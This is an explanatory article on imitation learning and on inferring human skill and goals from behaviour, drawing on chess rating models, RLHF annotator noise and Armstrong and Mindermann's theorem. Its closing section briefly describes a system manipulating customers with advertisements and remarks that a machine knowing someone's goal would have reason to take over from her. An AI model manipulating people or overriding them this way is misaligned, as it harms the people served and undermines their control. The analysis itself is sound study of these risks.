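# Inferring human skill from behaviour, and why it matters for imitating people safely

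## Skill, goals and imitation: the basic ideas

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a behaviour from examples, usually human ones, instead of from hand-written rules or trial and error. Robots learn to grasp cups this way, some chess programs learn to play like people, and language models learn from human writing and later from people's judgements of their answers. The people who supply the examples differ in skill, and the data seldom include a reliable record of who is good. Inferring skill from behaviour means estimating how well people do something from what they do, which affects how closely a machine should copy them.

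Suppose a robot records a warehouse worker packing parts onto a tray. She takes one part out of a container, puts the container back on its shelf, and a minute later fetches it again for a second part. This takes two more moves than necessary. She may have little skill and not have looked far enough ahead. She may falsely believe, for example, that the bench has room for only one part at a time, in which case her moves made sense given that belief. She may have made no mistake, because she cares more about keeping the bench clear for a colleague than about the number of moves. Or she may be packing badly on purpose because she doesn't want the robot to take over her job.

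The recording is the same in all four cases, but the robot ought to respond differently to each. With a beginner, it should keep her goal (a full tray in few moves) and look for a better way to reach it. With a worker who is wrong about the bench, it should ignore this move but can still rely on her wherever her belief is true. Somebody should also tell her about the bench. If she wants the bench clear, the robot should copy the move exactly, because "correcting" it would make things worse. If she means to mislead, the robot should learn from someone else, because she chose which moves to show and even the good ones are suspect.

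### Copying the action or inferring the goal

The worker is a *demonstrator*, a person whose behaviour a machine observes to learn from it, and the robot is an *imitator*, a system that learns to act as its demonstrators do. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, the worker's policy includes putting the container back three times in ten when one part is still to come. A *reward function* represents a person's goal by assigning a number to each outcome or action according to how good it is for that person. The worker's reward function might give a hundred points for a full tray and subtract one point for every move.

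*Behavioural cloning* imitates a demonstrator by predicting their action in each situation, and it treats every demonstration as equally good. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) gives the example of a small drone that flew down a forest trail after training on images from cameras worn by a hiker, each paired with the direction the hiker walked.

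*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the difference as asking how an expert does a task versus asking why. From the hiker's footage, such a method might infer that the hiker prefers dry, level ground. A drone could then use that preference to plan a route through a forest that nobody had filmed.

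*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward model. Engineers fit the reward model to the judgements of *annotators*, people who label or compare outputs. An annotator might mark the clearer of two explanations of a tax rule, and after many thousands of such choices the language model produces more explanations like the ones annotators chose. RLHF is closer to the second method than to cloning because it uses the choices as evidence about a reward.

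*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) treats a person's policy as reflecting both what the person wants and how skilled they are at choosing actions that serve that goal. It measures skill against the person's own objective, so a worker who wants a clear bench and keeps it clear is an expert, even if she looks slow to a supervisor who counts moves.

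### Why a copy keeps the mistakes

Cloning does not take the policy apart into its two ingredients. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, describe it as maximum likelihood estimation: it selects the policy under which the recorded actions were most probable. In the simplest setting, with a finite list of situations and no attempt to generalise from one to another, the answer is just a frequency:

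probability of action a in situation s = (times the demonstrator took a in s) / (times the demonstrator was in s)

If the worker put the container back too early in 30 cases out of 100, the copy does so with probability 0.3. This probability does not depend on whether the action was good.

A copy of several demonstrators becomes their average. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that when all demonstrators face the same situations and contribute equally, a perfect copy of the data can never earn a higher average reward than the best of them. If one worker errs 10 times in 100 and another errs 50 times, the copy errs 30 times, which is better than the second worker but worse than the first.

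A model that imitates people can avoid some of their errors, but not all. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most probable actions. Near zero, it almost always takes the most probable one, which amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games by players rated no higher than 1000 or 1300, and at a temperature of 0.001 both models played at around 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform them, and they link this to less diverse data. A majority vote removes mistakes that different people make in different places, but it reinforces mistakes that most of them share. If six workers in ten make the same wrong move, the model will make it almost every time.

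All this describes cloning under good conditions. In a task with many steps, a small error can put the copy in situations that no demonstrator encountered. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, after which the robot's camera shows views that were not in the training data. One error then leads to others, so the copy may end up worse than the person.

Some methods try to limit the damage by giving less weight to less reliable demonstrators. For that they need a number.

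### A number for skill

The number is an *expertise level*, an estimate of how closely a person's choices follow the best choices for the goal. The usual way to get one is *Boltzmann rationality*, a model in which better options are chosen exponentially more often:

P(a) = exp(β · r(a)) / Σ exp(β · r(b))

Here r(a) is the reward of option a, exp(x) means e to the power x, and the sum runs over every option b that the person could have taken. The coefficient β measures skill. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the scale below zero, to people who reliably choose the worse option. (A warning for anyone who reads the papers: Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić put β in the denominator, so in their notation a large β marks a novice.)

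With two options and a known goal, β takes one line to compute. If the better option is worth Δ units more and the person picks it with probability p, then

β = ln(p / (1 − p)) / Δ

A person who picks the better option 80 times in 100, when it is worth 1 unit more, has β = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39. One who picks it 60 times in 100 has β = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, about 0.41. The model then predicts how much rarer each person's mistakes should be when more is at stake. If the better option is worth 3 units more, the first person should choose it about 98 times in 100 and the second about 77 times.

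People may not always follow the Boltzmann formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an alternative, which it traces to Christiano and colleagues (2017), in which the annotator follows the formula in 90% of cases and answers at random in the rest. Such an annotator still gets one in twenty easy comparisons wrong, however much is at stake.

The calculation depends on knowing Δ. If the better option was worth 2 units more, the same 80 choices in 100 would give a β of about 0.69. The choices determine only the product of β and Δ. The same survey therefore notes that β is not identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would not single out one value, without a calibration reward (a goal the observer already knows). Even with the units fixed, skill and goals cannot be separated without assumptions. Many systems do not estimate β and leave it at 1.

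*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* derives the Boltzmann formula by fixing how far a person falls short of the best reward on average, then taking the most random (maximum-entropy) way of choosing that falls short by that amount. Each size of shortfall gives one value of β. The formula therefore adds no further assumption about the person, which is attractive when the observer knows nothing else. This is also its weakness, because an observer often does know something else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that noise alone cannot account for all the ways in which people fail to act optimally. The worker with the false belief about the bench is not acting noisily, since she will put the container back every time.

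### Four kinds of evidence

Behaviour offers four kinds of evidence about skill: results, closeness to the best action, agreement with other people, and consistency.

Results, such as games won or moves per tray, are the most familiar evidence of skill. Using them assumes that the observer knows which result the person wanted, and that luck and the difficulty of the task do not outweigh the differences between people. The observer must also wait until the task is over.

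Closeness to the best action can be judged earlier, move by move. In *Incremental Estimation of Users’ Expertise Level*, Carreno-Medrano, Dahiya and colleagues had 28 people complete seven simulated packing tasks online, with instructions to use as few moves as possible. For each situation, a planning program calculated how many moves would remain after each possible action, and the estimator updated β after every choice. Ranking participants by β gave almost the same order as ranking them by total moves (correlations between −0.93 and −1.0, negative because skilled people use fewer moves). The close match is to be expected, because a person's total is the minimum plus the moves wasted by each choice, so the two rankings draw on nearly the same information. The more useful finding is that about 25 actions were enough for a strong correlation on most tasks, and that novices could be identified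 sooner than experts.

The method needs a known goal and a trustworthy source of best actions, and the person and the planner must have the same model of the task. Carreno-Medrano, Dahiya and colleagues acknowledge that a low β may come from a mismatch between the two models rather than a lack of ability.

Often nobody has the right answers, but people's skill can still be estimated from how much they agree with one another. Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012) showed this with 70 students in *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*. The students put sets of ten items in order, such as American holidays by date or cities by population, and predicted the final order of a football league and of a television contest. In the statistical model, everyone draws on one common ordering, each with a different amount of noise. The researchers estimated the ordering and the noise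 together from the rankings alone. On five of the six knowledge questions, a person's estimated noise correlated with their actual errors at 0.78 or higher. The correlation was 0.56 for the sixth, on world cities, 0.72 for the football league and 0.40 for the television contest. Students' ratings of their own knowledge beforehand were less accurate, with correlations no stronger than about 0.3. Statistical models of annotators, from 1979 onwards, also estimate reliability without an answer key.

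Inferring skill from agreement assumes that there is a shared truth and that people make their errors independently. The common ordering in the model is whatever the group shares, which Lee and colleagues distinguish from the facts. If most of the students shared a misconception, the one who knew better would get a poor rating.

Measuring consistency requires even less, since one person's behaviour is enough. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argue that an expert must treat different cases differently and similar cases alike. Their score divides a measure of how much a person's judgements differ between different cases by a measure of how much they vary between similar ones. A cattle judge scores high by grading strong and weak animals far apart and giving the same animal the same grade a week later. The observer must be able to present the same case twice,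 and must assume that the judge's consistent distinctions track something real, which they may not. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, mention the astrologer whose reasoning is consistent but has no link to performance. A demonstrator who misleads according to a plan would also score high.

### Rating people too high or too low

An estimate of skill can be too high or too low, and the two errors cause different problems. Suppose a learner watches five choices between two options to find out which one a person prefers. The person has β = 0.41 and so picks the better option 60 times in 100. About one time in three, most of the five choices will be the wrong option. If three are wrong and two are right, a learner using the correct β ends up with odds of only 1.5 to 1 for the wrong conclusion. A learner that sets β at 5, as though the person rarely slipped, gets odds of 148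 to 1 from the same choices and mistakes the person's errors for their goal.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove more generally that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In their simulations of a person moving around a grid of coloured squares, overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it, and they recommend choosing a lower β when in doubt.

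Underestimating a demonstrator's skill mostly means that the learner needs more data. Suppose a demonstrator never errs, and the learner wants odds of 100 to 1 before it settles on a goal. It needs 4 choices if it assumes a β of 1.39, and 12 to reach the same conclusion if it assumes 0.41. Underestimating skill can also lead a learner to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues let a learner choose between asking for demonstrations and asking for comparisons. When the simulated person was far better at comparisons, the default β of 1 was too low for those answers, and the learner chose its questions less well.

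Their remedy is to measure β first, by giving people a known goal and observing how well they pursue it. In a study of seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls, this improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people already got nearly right. The study was small, and the procedure assumes that people adopt the goal they are given. Measuring β also didn't help with one of the three simulated biases, optimism, in which a person misjudges how likely good outcomes are. Optimism is a false belief, like the worker's about the bench, and no value of β can model it as noise.

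A single value of β per person may be too coarse. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary between judgements, lowering it where a known bias is likely to distort the answer, so the same annotator can count for more on some questions than on others.

The advice to err towards underestimating skill applies to a learner that is trying to find out what someone wants. It is less safe for a machine that acts on what it infers. A robot that underestimates the packing worker's skill will attribute the containers she returns to clumsiness and pack the trays its own way. If she was keeping the bench clear for a colleague, the colleague will have nowhere to work.

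## Chess: measuring skill when the goal is known

The packing robot went wrong because it did not know what the worker wanted. In chess the rules supply the goal, which is to win, with a draw worth half a win. Engines, programs that search for the strongest move, have played better than any human since about 2005, so they can be used to grade each move a person makes. Players also have ratings, which are based only on results and so provide an independent check on skill estimates made from moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports over a billion online games in 2019, with players of every level and a record of each position, move and thinking time. Because chess offers all of this, an observer who cannot infer skill from behaviour in chess is unlikely to be able to do so in other settings.

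### Ratings from results

Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predict how two players will score against each other. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. If A has 1700 and B has 1500, the exponent is −0.5 and E is about 0.76, so A should take 76 points from 100 games. After each game a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that the chess federation chooses. With K = 20, A gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. The formula has the same shape as the Boltzmann model for two options, with the players' ratings in place of the rewards.

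Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to everybody's rating wouldn't change any predictions. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) gives ratings of 2831 for Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, and an estimated 3642 for Stockfish, the strongest engine. Stockfish's rating comes from a separate list for computers, so the gap can't be used to predict how a match between them would go. Masters are usually rated at least 2200 and grandmasters above 2500. Lichess, the free website that supplies most of the data below, uses Glicko-2, a rating system derived from Elo, and its average player is rated about 1525.

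Game results are a slow way to measure skill. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, points out that a professional may play only 50 games a year, but makes about 1,500 significant decisions in them.

### Ratings from moves

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) estimated players' strength from the moves they chose, without looking at who won. They took tournament games between players of nearly equal rating and used the chess engine Rybka 3 to value, in pawns, every reasonable move in each position. They then used those values to fit a model of how people choose moves.

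The model starts from the gap between the best move and each alternative, and shrinks the gap when one side is already well ahead. In a level position, a move that leaves the player one pawn down has a scaled gap δ of ln 2, or 0.69. For a player who is three pawns up, a move that gives one pawn back has a δ of ln(4/3), or 0.29. Two equations turn the gaps into probabilities:

y_i = exp(−(δ_i / s)^c)

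p_i = p_0^(1/y_i), with all the probabilities adding up to 1

Here p_0 is the probability of the best move and p_i is that of the i-th alternative. Regan and Haworth describe the player by a sensitivity s and a consistency c. A player with a smaller s is better at telling apart moves of similar value, and a player with a larger c avoids poor moves more reliably. If c were 1 and the probabilities were proportional to the y values, this would be the Boltzmann model with β = 1/s. Regan and Haworth tried proportional probabilities, but the version above fitted better.

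These are some of the values they fitted to games from 2006–2009. The last column is Regan's later estimate of the players' rating from their moves alone.

| Players' Elo rating | s | c | Chose the engine's first move | Rating estimated from moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.078 | 0.503 | 56.3% | 2690 |
| 2400 | 0.098 | 0.483 | 51.8% | 2422 |
| 2000 | 0.139 | 0.454 | 46.1% | 1909 |
| 1600 | 0.165 | 0.431 | 42.9% | 1561 |

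Suppose a level position offers two moves, one of them half a pawn worse than the other. With the values in the table, a 2700 player finds the better move about 83 times in 100 and a 1600 player about 74 times. If there are six inferior moves instead of one, all half a pawn worse, the figures fall to 73 and 55. Having many plausible inferior moves hurts weaker players more, so the model needs the value of every move, not only the one played.

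To get from s and c to a rating, Regan calculates the average scaled error that a player with those values would make on a fixed set of positions from world championship games. A straight line then converts the error into a rating:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

An average error of 0.0572 corresponds to a rating of about 2690, and a player who made no errors would be rated 3571. Regan fitted this line to players rated 2200 to 2700 in 2006–2009, which partly explains the agreement at the top of the table. Games from 1976–1979 are a fairer test, where the method estimates 2559 for players rated 2500 and 2277 for players rated 2300. Regan and Haworth conclude that ratings have hardly inflated since the 1970s. The estimates are rougher below 2200, and are off by 91 points for players rated 2000.

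Regan and Haworth wanted to grade moves with an engine far stronger than the best humans. But they estimated that Rybka, at the search depth they used, played at a rating of about 2650 to 2700, no better than the strongest players in their sample. When one of those players saw further than the engine, the model counted a good move as an error. The model also treats each move as a separate decision, although players follow plans that last several moves.

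Even the goal needed some adjustment. Regan and Haworth shrank the gaps in one-sided positions because players made larger errors there. A player who is three pawns up may not care about small differences, since the game is won anyway. Regan and Haworth lean towards another explanation, that people see such differences less well. The fit is the same whether the larger errors come from what players want or from how good they are.

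Ratings estimated from moves have wide error bars, even with hundreds of moves. In the 1972 world championship match, Bobby Fischer's 680 moves give him a rating of 2650, with a 95% range from 2496 to 2805. Boris Spassky's give him 2643, although he lost the match clearly. Regan's early tests suggest that the true ranges are up to 1.4 times as wide. The game results alone would have given about as precise an estimate. If twenty games between equals are like coin tosses, they determine one player's rating, given the other's, to within about 155 points either way, and draws narrow the range further. The advantage of using moves is that the estimate doesn't depend on the opponent's strength and works for people who lived before ratings existed. With few moves, though, it is nearly useless. Augustus Mongredien, who played a match against Paul Morphy in 1859, gets 1194 from 133 moves, with a range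 from 557 to 1831.

### Predicting what people play

Regan and Haworth describe a weak player as someone who chooses less carefully from the engine's list of moves. If that were the only difference between weak and strong players, a weakened engine should play like a weak human. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested this by limiting how many moves ahead Stockfish could search and comparing its choices with those of people. The limited versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. At almost every level of human skill, the best predictor was one of the stronger versions. A weakened engine can lose as often as a weak human while making different mistakes. This doesn't refute the Boltzmann model, because limiting the search is different from adding Boltzmann noise, but it is a reason not to assume that changing a single parameter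 turns a model of an expert into a model of a beginner.

They instead trained nine neural networks, called Maia, to imitate people directly by predicting their next move from the position and the moves just before it. Each network was trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Each was most accurate for players near its own band, with peak accuracies between 50.8% and 52.9% for the networks they list. Letting the networks search ahead, as engines do, lowered their accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

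The predictions of nine separate networks don't fit together into a consistent picture of how people improve. They might predict that players handle a position correctly at 1300, get it wrong at 1400 and get it right again at 1500. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. The probability it gives to the correct move rises steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia. In the remaining positions, nearly three in four, the predicted progress still goes backwards at some point.

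*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text. It represents a rating as a blend of a "weak" and a "strong" setting, so 1500 and 1505 have almost the same representation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) adopted this blend for Maia-3, with a scale up to 5000, so a user can request more skill than any human has. They trained Maia-3 on fast Lichess games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that all levels counted equally. On 884,049 positions from other games, it predicted 57.1% of the moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia, 52.0% for Maia-2, and 55.7% for Allie, or 55.9% with some search.

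No predictor can come near 100% accuracy, because people with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. Strong players are more predictable. In the tests that *Matilda* (2026) reports, Maia-3's accuracy rises from 52.1% for players rated 900 to 1200 to 61.2% for those rated 2500 to 2800, then drops to 58.0% for those rated above 2800. The test games were slower than those in Maia-3's training data.

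A rating also leaves out the circumstances of play. The model in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) takes the players' remaining time as an input. It beats Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when the player is almost out of time. Shuffling the clock data removes 4.3 of the 4.92 points, so most of that gain comes from the clock. Maia-3's developers left out moves made under severe time pressure because they are noisier. An observer who rated someone from such moves without seeing the clock would mistake haste for lack of skill.

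### What a few games reveal

A move predictor can also be used to estimate a player's rating from their moves. Suppose the network for 1900 gives the move that someone played a probability of 0.3, and the network for 1100 gives it 0.2. That move favours the higher rating by 1.5 to 1, and the ratios for successive moves multiply. Most moves provide little evidence. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that their networks for 1100 and 1900 predict the same move in 65% of positions, and networks 200 points apart agree in up to 79%. If ten moves in a game favour the correct rating by 1.2 to 1 on average, one game gives odds of about 6 to 1, and five games give odds of about 9,000 to 1. Distinguishing a 1500 player from a 1600 player would take many more games.

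Identifying a person can be easier than measuring their skill. Monroe and colleagues cite work from 2021 that reliably identified individual players from a few of their games. But a player's favourite opening may identify them without showing how good they are.

Some models trained to imitate people also estimate skill, without being trained to. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied a language model trained to predict the next character in written records of chess games. He then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to estimate the rating of the player with the white pieces.

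Karvonen first tried to predict a player's exact rating between moves 25 and 35 of a game, but the results were hard to interpret. Most of the ratings lay close together, so even a probe on a network with random weights was off by only 215 points on average. He then tried the easier task of distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those above 2050, and the trained model did significantly better than the random one. Karvonen concludes that the model learned to estimate skill because this helps it predict the next character. He suggests that the estimate influences the choice of move in the last layers, but a successful probe shows only that the model contains the information. The test also leaves out players between 1550 and 2050, where most of the difficult cases are.

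If Karvonen is right, a model given the start of a badly played game should continue it badly, because the people who played such games kept playing badly.

### When the copy outplays the people it copied

The chess networks of Zhang and colleagues reached about 1500 after training on games by players rated no higher than 1000 or 1300. They were given less information than Maia. Their input was the written record of each game, with no ratings, board positions or statement of the rules. To measure the networks' strength, the researchers first rated three levels of Stockfish by playing them against Maia, then had each network play 100 games against each level. Both steps have errors, so the figure of 1500 is approximate, and at one point the researchers put the weaker network nearer 1450.

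An imitator can play better than the people it imitates because their mistakes cancel out. Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and plays each of six worse moves 10% of the time. An imitator that samples from this distribution also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most common move finds it every time.

Temperature moves the imitator between these two extremes. A temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales them to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the best move keeps its probability of 40%. At τ = 0.5 its probability rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%, and at τ = 0.25 it rises to 98%.

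Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for specialists. For example, three players might each always find the best move in a different third of all positions and choose at random among seven moves in the rest. Each player is then right 43% of the time. In any given position, one player is an expert and the other two are guessing, so the best move gets 43% of the choices, each of the others gets less than 10%, and the most common move is again always right.

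In real games, the network trained on players rated up to 1000 chose Stockfish's top move 22.6% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1, and 29.6% of the time at 0.001. Lowering the temperature improved winning chances by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that a few blunders often decide a weak player's game and that a vote can remove them, though most of the network's moves still differed from Stockfish's. Players also seldom vote on the same position, because after about move 16 most positions occur only once in the data, so the network has to treat similar positions as though they were the same.

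Besides this cancelling of noise, Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, lists four other ways an imitator can outdo people. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the usual answer will answer a question about water as a hydrologist would. A model can combine facts that no single person has all of. It may start with better assumptions about which patterns to expect. It can also use tacit knowledge. Many people recognise a persuasive text but can't write one, and a model that has learned to predict their judgements can search for a text that scores well.

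Cunningham also distinguishes between beating the average person, beating the best person overall, and beating whoever is best on each question. Cancelling errors and combining specialists can achieve the first two, but neither is enough for the third, because a vote among players can't produce a move that none of them would consider. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that their result shows errors being removed and gives no evidence of new ideas.

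In Cunningham's model, the imitator does worse than the experts when people answer questions outside their field, because it learns the average of good and bad answers. Chess players constantly answer such questions, since they must move in whatever position arises. Taking a vote can correct for this if their bad answers are scattered, as in the example of the three specialists, but not if the bad answers are the same.

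Suppose a position contains a trap, and six players in ten lose the game by taking a pawn, three find the right move, and one plays something else. An imitator that samples from these moves is right 30% of the time, and one that always plays the most common move is never right. In a mixture of such traps and the earlier positions, where sampling is right 40% of the time, playing the most common move still gives more correct moves overall if fewer than two positions in three are traps. But an opponent who knows the trap can set it in every game, and an imitator that always plays the most common move will fall into it every time.

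Shared mistakes are common in chess. Maia predicts human blunders better than engines do, which would be impossible if people chose their blunders at random. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar reason why their third network did not surpass the 1500-rated players it was trained on. They argue that a 1000-rated player may be much like a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players is more than noise. The lower variety of moves in the 1500 data gives this only limited support, because they could measure variety only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, mostly openings and endgames.

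Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2's top prediction for the lowest-rated players is a blunder and its top prediction for the highest-rated players is the best move. If those predictions are right, a vote among the lowest-rated players would choose the blunder in every one of these positions.

They tested whether the network stops representing the important features of a position when it is set to a low rating. They trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in its activations. The probes were about 96% accurate at every rating. They then retrained only the last layer, which turns the activations into a move, using the best moves as targets. On new positions from the same collection, the network's accuracy at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. An imitator's weak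 play is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the information to play well.

The retraining needed correct answers, which matched what Maia-2 already predicted for the strongest players. A vote among the weaker players could not have supplied them. Maia-2 could learn how stronger and weaker players differ because every game in its training data came with the players' ratings. When demonstrators have no ratings, an algorithm must estimate how reliable each one is, as ILEED does for chess endgames and for robot operators.

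## A theorem: behaviour alone does not separate skill from goals

Every estimate of skill in chess relied on knowing what the players wanted. Without that knowledge, even the simplest choice is ambiguous. Suppose a person picks option A over option B 80 times in 100. As in the earlier example, her choices fix only the product of β and Δ, where Δ is now the amount by which A is better for her than B. Any two numbers whose product is 1.39 fit equally well:

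| β | Δ | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1 | She wants A and chooses fairly carefully |
| 13.9 | 0.1 | She barely prefers A, but chooses very precisely |
| −1.39 | −1 | She wants B and usually picks the wrong one |

The choices do show that she isn't guessing, because they are more than 200 million times as probable under any of these readings as under a coin toss. But they are exactly as probable if she wants A as if she wants B, and more choices wouldn't change that.

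The readings call for different kinds of help. Let one unit of reward be worth a minute of her time, and suppose she is about to receive B. A robot could swap it for A, but she would have to wait half a minute. The robot should make the swap if A is worth a whole minute more to her than B, but not if A is worth only a tenth of a minute more or if she prefers B.

Measuring her β first on a task with a known goal, as Ghosal and colleagues recommend, separates her skill from her goals only if she is equally good at that task and the one where her goal is unknown. She may be good at finding the quickest route through a building and bad at telling A from B. Or someone may have swapped the labels on A and B, so she reliably picks the one she doesn't want.

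### Every goal fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without assuming anything about a person's skill. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, the process that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything about how well or badly she pursues her goal, including her biases, false beliefs and lapses of memory. A pair (p, R) is a candidate explanation if p turns R into the policy she follows.

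The theorem assumes that the observer already knows her whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, and how the world responds to her actions. Further observation can't help, because the observer can already predict everything she does. Asking her what she wants doesn't help either, since her answer is one more action, and a planner can include lying or being mistaken about one's own goals.

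The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. The packing worker's behaviour is therefore compatible with every reward function, including ones that reward a full tray, an empty tray, or a tray sorted by colour.

A machine that acts on the wrong reward function can do badly. *Regret* is the difference between the best reward available and the reward actually obtained. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible. For example, suppose a machine has to hand the worker one of two parts, and one is worth 1 to her and the other −1. Handing over the wrong part has a regret of 2. If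 the machine doesn't know which part she wants, it can toss a coin, for an average regret of 1. Any rule that favours one part has a higher average regret if she wants the other.

Researchers on inverse reinforcement learning already knew of two milder ambiguities. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change which behaviour is best. This is harmless if the observer needs only the order of the person's preferences. Different goals can also make the same behaviour best in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching a perfectly rational person in enough other environments. More environments don't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because a planner may work well in one environment and badly in the next. They regard their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that facts alone never establish what ought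 to be.

### Why simplicity does not help

This result is unsurprising, because data can't single out one explanation if the observer takes every conceivable explanation seriously. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations. The more important part of the paper is an argument that this preference doesn't rule out the seemingly far-fetched explanation that a worker hates full trays and fills them by mistake every day.

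Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a thing. They then construct three pairs that fit any behaviour whatsoever:

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the worker | What a machine serving that goal would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no goal: ignores the reward and produces the observed policy | 0 for everything | She makes these movements and wants nothing | Anything |
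| Perfect: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Every move was exactly what she wanted | Copy her, mistakes included |
| Perfectly bad: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates every move she makes | Anything except what she did |

A system that clones behaviour acts as though the perfect planner were the right one.

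These pairs are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. In every pair that fits the worker, applying the planner to the reward function produces her policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Each pair in the table consists of that program plus a brief instruction, such as "give 1 point for doing what this program does". If the program took 10,000 bits, for instance, each of the three pairs might take 10,050.

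Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair is considerably longer. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A person's policy already includes the prices she would pay. An explanation of it must also specify how much of each price reflects her taste rather than the irrelevant number, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is extra information, because people who agree about what someone did may disagree about whether it was rational. Their judgements vary between and within cultures, and some people change their minds after hearing an opposing argument. If the extra information came to 500 bits, a preference for simplicity would favour the pairs in the table over the truth by a factor of 2 to the power 450.

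This step is an argument, not a proof, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its conclusion a conjecture. They can't formally define a "reasonable" explanation, because doing so would come close to solving the whole problem. They also point out that thinkers have searched for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years, which is suggestive at most.

The result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. We can change the true pair by putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and using a planner that removes it before planning. The behaviour is unchanged, and the new pair is only a few bits longer. If the worker in fact wants to make few moves and sometimes slips, an almost equally simple explanation is that she wants to make as many moves as possible and is terrible at it. This extends the earlier ambiguity between wanting A and wanting B to everything she does.

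Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a measure of simplicity wouldn't favour the true explanation even if it counted computing time. Such a measure would penalise the perfect planner in the table if the planner had to run the worker's policy once for every available action to find the one that earns the point. But they argue that a planner that can read the program for the reward function will find the worker's policy inside it and run it only once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated doesn't help either, because one can divide all situations into two groups and use the planner without a goal in one group and the perfect planner in the other.

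### What the theorem leaves open

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language could have a one-character name for the true pair, which would make that pair the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which a short program can reverse a reward function or build the pairs in the table. Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But a language that needed a long program to add a minus sign would be strange, so the result about opposites is hard to avoid by choosing a different language.

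The theorem also doesn't limit prediction. All the candidate pairs produce the same policy, so they all give the same prediction of what the worker will do next. But they differ in what they imply would be good for her, which matters when a machine does something she wouldn't have done herself, such as correcting a mistake.

This ambiguity matters even more when the machine can influence the person it is observing. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the product. The customers may be rational and now want the product, or they may want what they always wanted and the advertisements made them act against it. Both explanations fit everything the customers did before and after seeing the advertisements, but the system has served them only if the first is true. Even a machine that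 knew a person's true goal would have a reason to take over from her if she pursued it badly, because the machine could achieve more of it.

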